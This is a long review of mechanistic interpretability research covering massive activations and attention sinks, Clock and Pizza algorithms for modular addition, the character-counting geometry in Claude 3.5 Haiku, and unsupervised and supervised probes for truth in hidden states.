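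The theorem is consistent with both results because it applies to any matrix with one very long row, however the model was trained. If it explains most compression valleys, the DynamicTanh model should have many sinks but a shallow valley, and the models with long-context training should have a deep valley but few sinks. Measuring matrix entropy in these models would test this. If the prediction holds, valleys and sinks are separate effects that pre-normalised models usually produce together.

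### The layer where massive activations arise

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports that massive activations in existing models originate in one early layer, where the first token's hidden state grows abruptly. This layer is between layer 2 and layer 7 in the ten models listed. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, for texts of any kind and from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens long. The normalisation step before that layer's feed-forward block enlarges the first token more than the others, through its learned scaling factors, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it several hundred times. Later layers mostly pass the result on.

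Sun and colleagues describe the amplification in more detail. Feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models compute two sets of numbers from the hidden state and multiply them pairwise, after applying a nonlinear function to one set. For tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, that function leaves its input nearly unchanged, so the output depends on the square of the input. In the affected coordinates it is approximately

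$$\lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state, $s$ is a direction of length 1 that these coordinates share, and $\lambda$ is a large constant. With 4,096 coordinates, $\tilde h$ has length 64. If it points exactly along $s$, the output is 4,096 times $\lambda$. If its cosine similarity with $s$ is only 0.1, the output is about 41 times $\lambda$. (The paper's last version of this formula omits the square, which would make the difference tenfold instead of a hundredfold.)

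The first token reaches this direction so reliably because it can attend only to itself. The attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first, though the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and other delimiters are in a similar situation because they attend mainly to themselves in early layers.

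This kind of feed-forward block makes the amplification efficient but isn't essential. When Sun and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks with single linear layers, or with more attention, the largest activations still reached 688 and 637, building up gradually over several layers.

Both papers place the origin in the feed-forward block of layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen2.5 7B, Shi and colleagues name layer 4, while Sun and colleagues find large contributions from layers 4 and 5, so a single layer doesn't explain every model. The results differ more for Llama, where Shi and colleagues place the origin in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B, but the ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues worked in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B. These are different versions of the model, and the texts may also have begun with different tokens.

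Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks result from massive activations and not from the softmax. This may be right for some of the models they examined, but the sinks in the DynamicTanh model rule it out as a general explanation. Their own heatmaps also cast doubt on it, because they already show a sink in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where attention runs before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activation. They suggest that the first token's hidden state has already become rigid by then. If so, the sink begins before the massive activation does.

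Their masking experiments do show how much a finished model can depend on these values. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they set the first token's largest coordinates to zero before the attention blocks. Accuracy on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 86.7% to 29.1%, compared with 57.5% when they masked random coordinates. Their proposed method, which instead masks coordinates with large normalisation factors, raised the model's average over five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9 when it masked a tenth of them. But the same kind of masking slightly lowered all five scores they report for Llama 3.1 8B, so it is not a general improvement.

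## Modular addition: one circular geometry and two proposed algorithms

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). A transformer with a single layer can learn such sums, and it is small enough for researchers to attempt a complete account of how it gets from input to answer, which is not feasible for BERT or Llama. Two groups published such accounts in 2023. Both found circles in the embeddings but proposed different computations on them.

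### Numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with four heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The model first memorised these pairs and learned to add new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

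They then broke the embeddings down into waves with a Fourier transform. Only six frequencies were present to any real extent, and later parts of the model relied on five of them. For each frequency $k$, the embedding of a number $a$ contains the point

$$\big(\cos(w_ka),\,\sin(w_ka)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

which lies on a circle. Going from one number to the next moves the point by $k/113$ of a full turn, so each frequency arranges the numbers around its circle in a different order.

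*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but not every model has it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the embeddings met their strict criterion for circles in 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of their deeper ones. Some of the other models arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

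### The Clock adds angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their model adds the two angles by means of trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

To add 8 and 6 on a clock face, where each hour is 30°, place 8 at 240°, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 at 180°, the point (−1, 0). The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The model then gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The logit is 1 for $c = 2$, 0.87 for $c = 1$ and $c = 3$, and −1 for $c = 8$.

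With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours only slightly less, 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens this gap. If the model's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

The evidence that the logits have this form is strong because it includes interventions. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the model's loss, and removing them made the model do worse than uniform guessing. These experiments don't establish which part of the network does the multiplying, though Nanda and colleagues attributed it to the attention and feed-forward blocks together.

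### The Pizza adds vectors

Zhong and colleagues doubted that every such network multiplies. Attention heads can compute products because they multiply attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the inputs. The researchers therefore compared a standard transformer with one in which they fixed all attention weights at 1, so its heads could only add. Both models learned to add modulo 59 and had almost perfectly circular embeddings.

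For the network with uniform attention, they proposed an algorithm that starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The vector on the right points at half the sum of the two angles. The factor in front of it shrinks as the two points move apart and is 0 when they are opposite. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is again 2.

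Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, but not always on the same side. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, directly across from the midpoint of 8 and 6. The network therefore has to ignore the sign, which it can do with absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. For a midpoint $(x,y)$, one version computes

$$\alpha=|x|-|y|,\qquad \beta=\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}$$

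For 8 and 6 this gives (0.32, 0.61), which is at 63° instead of 60°. The logits, $\alpha\cos(wc)+\beta\sin(wc)$, are 0.69 for the answer 2, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1. A real network can approximate the doubling better by using more neurons. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 neurons for a single circle.

With exact doubling, the logit for answer $c$ is

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

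which is the Clock's logit times a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. These four pairs all add up to 2:

| Pair | Angle between them | Midpoint | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0° | (0.87, 0.50) | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 60° | (−0.75, −0.43) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 120° | (−0.43, −0.25) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | 180° | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

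A single Pizza can't solve 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, and every opposite pair has its midpoint at the centre, whatever its sum. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak signals. Using several circles helps because a pair that is far apart on one can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the uniform-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the standard network with three.

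### Two tests for telling them apart

One test, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and have a cosine similarity of 1. For a pure Clock, the similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which is 0.5 for 8 and 6 and averages 0 over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.99 in the uniform-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one, so the standard network was some way from a pure Clock.

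The other test, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. If $L_{i,j}$ is the logit that the network gives to the right answer for $i+j$, the measure is

$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_d \mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

where $p$ is the modulus and std is the standard deviation. The numerator holds the difference $d$ between the inputs fixed. In a pure Pizza nothing else affects these logits, so $q$ is 0. The measured values were 0.17 with uniform attention and 0.85 with standard attention. In a pure Clock, however, all correct logits are equal, and $q$ is 0 divided by 0. A high value therefore depends on other variation in the logits, and it is better evidence against a Pizza than for a Clock.

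How well each formula fits the logits is a less reliable guide to which algorithm a network uses. On single circles of the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted more flexible versions of each formula to artificial data from the other algorithm, and each explained 81% of the variance.

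To find out what determines which algorithm a network uses, Zhong and colleagues mixed uniform and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly uniform attention used the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention used the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to become Clocks. They suggest this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. After several tries, they obtained a Pizza with fully learned attention and a width of 1,024. One network with fully learned attention also showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, but the pattern later faded.

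Researchers therefore can't identify the algorithm from circular embeddings alone, because it depends on what the later layers do with those representations of the inputs. They also can't identify a production language model's algorithm just from curves in its hidden states.

### The 2025 re-analysis

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, disputed that there were two algorithms at all. They compared four architectures that add modulo 59:

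| Architecture | Input to the first layer of neurons |
|---|---|
| MLP-Add | The sum of the two embeddings |
| MLP-Concat | The two embeddings side by side |
| Attention 0.0 | The output of uniform attention (supposedly a Pizza) |
| Attention 1.0 | The output of learned attention (supposedly a Clock) |

They looked at the number each neuron receives just after attention, before the ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. They grouped the neurons by frequency and treated each input pair as a point, with one coordinate per neuron in the group. If attention had already added the angles, pairs with the same sum would coincide and the points would form a circle. If it had only added the vectors, the points would fill a disc.

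In the original Clock network, downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' files, the points formed a disc and looked almost the same as those of the original Pizza network. In both networks, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance. The points of MLP-Concat needed four components and formed a torus, the surface of a ring, on which each input has its own angle.

A theorem accounts for both shapes. It assumes that each neuron receives

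$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which inputs excite the neuron most. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the points form a disc, and otherwise they form a torus. The Clock's circle can't occur. But the formula contains no product of the two inputs, so it excludes the Clock by assumption, and the case depends on how well real neurons fit it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had tested this on networks of several depths and found that it fits first-layer neurons very well.

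Nanda and colleagues had described neurons with products of sines and cosines, but they fitted the activations after the ReLU. The ReLU can create such products by itself. Suppose that each neuron passes its activation to the logit for $c$ with weight $\cos(wc+\phi_L+\phi_R)$. Averaged over many neurons with evenly spread phases, the logit is

$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))\quad\text{if }\phi_L=\phi_R$$
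$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(w(a+b-c))\quad\text{if the phases are independent}$$

Equal phases thus produce the Pizza's logits and independent phases produce the Clock's, although the neurons do the same thing in both cases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with independent phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

MLP-Concat has no attention, yet it has the low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance expected of a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that these two tests detect whether the phases differ. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in all its networks. These values rule out a Pizza by Zhong and colleagues' threshold of 0.6, but given the MLP-Concat result, they don't show that attention multiplies.

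### How similar the networks are

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most. When the phases are equal, this pair consists of two equal numbers. They compared the resulting distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The discrepancy between the two attention architectures was 0.034. These two differed from MLP-Add by 0.097 and 0.124, and from MLP-Concat by 0.199 and 0.172. All five differences were statistically significant.

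They also compared shapes by their Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Across 100 training runs for each model, the first layer mostly gave a disc in the two attention architectures and MLP-Add, and a torus in MLP-Concat. Later layers tended towards a circle in all four. This is a weak test of whether two discs are equivalent, because a line segment and a solid ball also have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0). The phases and principal components are better evidence.

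Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write in their abstract that uniform and learned attention "implement the same algorithm", but the heading of their results has "nearly the same", which fits the data better. Gradient symmetry still separated the two architectures fairly well, with a discrepancy of 0.775, although some individual networks overlapped. The discrepancy for distance irrelevance was only 0.21. They also found a few neurons in the learned-attention networks that received a term in $a+b$ directly, and they describe attention there as a weak non-linearity. One of Zhong and colleagues' original experiments is hard to explain if both networks are Pizzas. When they kept a single circle, the accuracy of the uniform-attention network fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

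The re-analysis refutes the idea that learned attention passes the neurons an already computed sum of angles. Clock and Pizza are better understood as two extremes, and a trained network can lie between them. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids exist, but they expected some circles in a hybrid to work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

### What counts as the same algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a queue or a linked list. For modular addition, they propose an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 8 + 6 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and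 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same, so the answer modulo 12 is 2. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such divisors, but each frequency can still give more weight to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer. They showed that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks with learned embeddings followed this pattern.

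At this level of description, all four architectures use the same algorithm. But the description leaves out how a network combines two inputs on a circle, which is where Clock and Pizza differ, so it can't show that the distinction between them was mistaken. McCracken and colleagues also found that the architectures differ in their deeper layers, where transformers, unlike networks without attention, need terms in $a+b$.

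Which level matters depends on what one wants to predict. The shared strategy is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will learn. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong after a circle is removed requires knowing how its logits depend on distance, which can differ between networks with uniform and learned attention. If "the same algorithm" means only that two networks give the same answers, then all networks with perfect accuracy use the same algorithm, including those without circles.

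In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) make the stronger claim that the arrangement of points in a model implies its algorithm. Their transformer's hidden states have only two coordinates, so every step fits on a flat plot without distortion. Whenever a plus sign appears in a sequence of numbers, the model has to output the most recent even number. In its embeddings, the even numbers are spread out, the odd ones sit close together, and the plus sign is far from both. This suggests which distinctions matter, but not how the model finds the most recent even number. To explain that, they also needed the queries, keys and values, and a map of which output the model predicts at each point of the plane. As with modular addition, they could read the algorithm from the geometry only by following the geometry through every layer. They trained a single model from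 one random seed, and another run might solve the task differently.

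## Counting characters in a line: Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have also traced the geometry of hidden states from layer to layer in a full-sized language model, for one narrow skill. Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width, and models trained on such text learn to predict the breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this. Anthropic first published the study online in October 2025. The study combines probes with analysis of hidden-state geometry and attention heads, and tests the results with interventions.

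### The task

Suppose that a text has lines of at most 50 characters. The current line has 42 characters so far and ends in "also called", so 8 remain. Whether the next word fits depends on its length, including the space before it:

| Next word | Characters needed | Line would reach | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| tin | 4 | 46 | the word |
| aluminum | 9 | 51 | a line break |

In the second case, Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79. The input includes neither the tokens' character counts nor the line width, so the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

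For their main dataset, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

### The count as a curve

A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 (the study counts layers from 0) predicts the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985. However, other evidence indicates that Haiku does not store the count as a single number along one direction.

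The first hint came from learned features, which are directions that an unsupervised method extracts from a model's activations. Ten features responded to the character count, each over its own range. Two that were active on the word "called" responded to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the counts get larger. If the model stored the count along one direction, it is not obvious why there would be so many features.

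Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. The 150 averages form a helix-like curve in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the next three. The curve is intrinsically one-dimensional but bends through about six dimensions.

The count is approximate. Probes that choose among the 150 possible values have a typical error of 5 characters. Later layers make the estimate more precise.

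### Why a curve separates nearby counts

If the model represented counts along a straight line, the vectors for large counts would have to be very long. The normalisation before each block keeps only a vector's direction, so it would bring these vectors close together. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this, but it would take 150 dimensions, and the vector for 42 would be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the one for 150.

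A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. As a simplified example, put each count $c$ on two circles at once, one turning by 2° per character and the other by 10°:

$$v(c)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos 2c,\ \sin 2c,\ \cos 10c,\ \sin 10c)$$

Every vector has length 1. Neighbouring counts are 0.13 apart, compared with 0.03 if there were only the slow circle. The fast circle alone would confuse counts 36 apart, and the slow one distinguishes them. The cosine similarity of two counts that differ by $d$ is

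$$\tfrac12(\cos 2d+\cos 10d)$$

which is 0.99 for neighbours, −0.10 for counts 18 apart and 0.65 for counts 36 apart.

Haiku's average vectors show the same rise and fall, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. In their explanation, vectors that resemble only their neighbours would need many dimensions, and the best approximation in five dimensions has ripples. Waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which are optimal by definition. The paper calls such curves optimal, but this depends on which pattern of similarities one assumes the model needs.

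### How heads compare the count with the width

Haiku represents the line width on a second curve, in the hidden states of the line-break tokens. Attention heads that the study calls boundary heads compare the two curves. The query comes from the current token and reflects the count, and the key comes from an earlier line break and reflects the width.

In the simplified example, a head that turns the first circle by 10° and the second by 50° moves every count five places along the curve, from $v(i)$ to $v(i+5)$. The dot product with the vector for width $k$ is then largest when $k=i+5$, so the head attends most to the line break when five characters remain, whatever the width. This would not work if the count and width were stored as plain numbers, because their product does not measure how close the end of the line is. Multiplying 42 by 50 gives 2,100 with 8 characters remaining, while multiplying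 100 by 150 gives 15,000 with 50 remaining.

Gurnee and colleagues found such a shift in Haiku by comparing probes for the character count with probes for the line width. In the hidden states, the two sets match best at equal values, but the highest cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After applying a boundary head's query and key matrices, the highest similarity is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

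One such head is not enough to determine how many characters remain. In the example, the head with an offset of 5 gives the same score, 0.93, when 2 characters remain and when 8 remain. A second head with an offset of 10 scores 0.57 and 0.97, so together they distinguish the two cases. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. The first head in one set responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed output of all three distinguishes every value in the relevant range. Two directions capture 92% of the variance in this sum.

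### Whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the layers, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If $r$ is the remaining space and $l$ is the length, the word fits when

$$r-l\ge 0$$

(The paper reverses this, giving it as the condition for a break.) Because the two quantities have separate directions, a flat boundary can separate the cases. In the example, $r-l$ is 4 for "tin" and −1 for "aluminum".

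Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average vectors and applied it to real text. Given one random place that needed a line break and one that did not, it ranked the first higher in 91% of cases. Some errors occurred where Haiku expected a different word. Haiku also seems to compare the space left in the line with only the most likely next word. If it instead moved the probability of every overlong word to the line break, its other predictions should resemble those for the same text without line breaks, but they were quite different.

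### Several heads build the count

The model starts its count from the length of each token, which the embeddings contain. The five most important heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The average outputs of each layer 0 head lie almost on a straight line, and only the sum across heads is curved.

For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends mainly to the last line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. By the time it stops attending to the line break, about eight tokens have usually passed, and its output favours a count of about 40. If the recent tokens are short, the output shifts towards 10 to 35. Other heads switch at different points, and the layer 1 heads refine the total.

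The line break acts as an attention sink for these heads. The attention weight on it falls as the line gets longer, and each head's output depends on that weight, whereas the [SEP] token in BERT only absorbs unused weight.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the curve by zeroing the curve's main directions in one early layer. The model's loss rose considerably where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of random directions.

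They also altered the count at the end of the "aluminum" text. In three neighbouring early layers, they replaced the average vector for a count of 42 with the average for another count $c$:

$$h'=h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

They adjusted the previous token to match. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. The same two experiments also worked on the two-dimensional representation of the remaining characters. The paper plots the sizes of these effects but doesn't give the numbers in its text. The ablation's selective effect is good evidence that the ablated part has a specific function, since general damage would have harmed other predictions too.

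Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some heads that usually attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to the characters "@@" in listings of code changes. When "@@" was inserted into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well, which disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. A few, mostly symbols from code, had a strong effect. Insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This correlation supports the account, although unusual symbols could also disrupt the prediction in other ways.

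### What one method would have missed

An attention map of a boundary head shows that, near the end of a line, the head attends to a line break. A reader could mistake this for an ordinary attention sink, because the map contains neither the line width nor the character count. The linear probe would have suggested a number line, and its accuracy would not have revealed a curve. Finding the curve required averages based on labels for the count, and without the heads' matrices, the curve would not have shown how Haiku compares two counts.

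The researchers first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress. They did not distinguish the current count from the line width, did not expect to find the width only on line-break tokens, and started by probing for a single direction. They then used the learned features to identify which quantities to look for, and this choice of labels mattered more here than the accuracy of the probes.

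### Limits and tests on open models

The study covers one task in one model whose weights are not public. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that is common in training text and Haiku does well, and they expect such tasks to have unusually clear mechanisms. They did not determine how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one line width, or how it handles uncertainty, multi-token words and documents with varying widths. Their account of counting also omits the feed-forward blocks, because attention had about four times as much effect on the count.

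Others have since repeated parts of the work on open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used text wrapped at 150 characters:

| Model | Line breaks predicted (%) | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4 |
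| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9 |

Most of these models have a smooth curve like Haiku's, though theirs needs fewer dimensions and is clearest in later layers. How well a probe reads a property can differ from how well the model uses it. The probe does slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, even though that model predicts far fewer line breaks correctly.

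T-Tech also fitted a period of about 155 characters to the curves in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The period probably reflects the range of counts in the data, since PCA on a smooth sequence tends to produce waves about as long as the sequence. Showing that these models count in cycles of 155 would require finding the same period with other line widths.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three main directions of the character count from layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. This sharply increased the error in placing line breaks, while removing three random directions did not. They then trained a small addition to the model to make the count's curve a more regular helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying only the improved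 helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something that mattered outside those three dimensions.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, by Chaudhari, tracked how the curve formed in a small transformer trained only on line breaks. The curve appeared abruptly, at the same time as the model's predictions became accurate. Ablating the count directions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

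### Brackets, indentation and tables

In July 2026, Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They examined the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, rows and columns in tables, and the size of numbers. For each value of a quantity, they averaged the hidden states and measured how much of the variance between the averages lay along one direction. These are the lowest and highest shares across the layers:

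| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.78–0.98 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.65–1.00 |
| Indentation | 0.47–0.64 | 0.43–0.52 | 0.46–0.98 |
| Table row | 0.44–0.74 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.51–1.00 |

The share for bracket depth is already high at the embedding layer. Bassi and Tomar infer that the depths are organised there, while attention heads build up indentation and table rows through the layers. They attribute the difference to whether the model can compute the quantity from the token itself.

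The bracket result is weaker than it appears. An opening bracket has the same embedding at every depth, so any early difference between the averages must come from different tokens being common at different depths. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only the average for depth 0 is clearly different. Two clusters always lie along one line, so a high share doesn't show that the model orders the depths. The probes for depth reached 99% accuracy in training but only 53 to 57% on new tokens.

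For indentation and table rows, Qwen3-4B's share jumps to almost 1 in the middle layers. The jump might be a sign of construction, but it also resembles the massive activations that Shi and colleagues traced to layer 7 of the same model. A few huge coordinates could produce it if the averages for indentation 0 or row 0 included first tokens.

The study's measure of twisting also differs from the shift in Haiku. It compares the distances between the averages before and after multiplication by a head's query matrix, and is 0 if the distances keep the same proportions. The rotation in the two-circle example would score 0 because a pure rotation preserves every distance. The highest scores for indentation were 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Some heads therefore distort the arrangement, but this doesn't show that they compare two quantities as Haiku's boundary heads do.

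The follow-up better supports the finding that a few directions hold most of the readable information about an ordered quantity. When Bassi and Tomar replaced three directions with those of a token with a different label, probe accuracy fell by 49 to 67 percentage points for indentation and by 58 to 69 for table rows. Replacing random directions lowered it by at most 1 point. In the Gemma models they also found learned features that respond to particular values, as in Haiku, though for indentation and rows these mostly detect the value 0. Number size had no orderly curve in any of the three models, though probes could partly predict it. The study measured only how the replacements affected what a probe could read, not whether they changed the text that the models predict.

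## Truth and deception read from hidden states

A researcher can label a text's character count with certainty by counting, and can label "Paris is in Japan" as false. But a probe that separates such false statements from true ones may rely on something correlated with truth, such as how probable the wording is. Deception is harder to label, because it depends on what the model itself represents as true and, on most definitions, on the purpose of the statement.

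### A truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's representation of truth without telling the probe which answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A linear probe converts the hidden state of each text into a probability, $p^+$ or $p^-$, that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

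$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't sum to 1, and the second penalises the easy solution of answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's hidden state, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could just detect the last word. The loss is also 0 for a probe that gets every answer exactly wrong, so someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

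Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one to mislead the models. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8%. This suggests hidden states can contain the right answer when the output is wrong. But most of the other models weren't misled, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

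Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from other yes-no properties of a question. For any such property, for example whether a film review ends with the word "Banana", a probe has a loss of 0 if it sets $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show whether a linear probe can compute a given property or whether training would find that probe, so the team tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts with film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

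When the prompt instead contained the opinion of a character called Alice and a statement that everyone copies her answers, the probes predicted her opinion and not the tone of the review. The statement made her opinion a good guide to how the text would continue, so the model's prominent representation of it is less surprising than the "Banana" result. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces such failures to CCS's implicit assumption that, once subtracting the averages has removed the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the next most prominent one is knowledge.

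### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to using labels but chose statements that a model is very likely to understand. The statements in each dataset follow one template, such as naming the country a city is in, translating a Spanish word, or comparing two numbers. Further datasets contain statements negated with "not" or joined with "and" or "or". Activation patching in LLaMA-2-13B showed that the hidden states over a statement's last word and full stop strongly affect whether the model then labels it "TRUE" or "FALSE". The rest of the study uses these hidden states.

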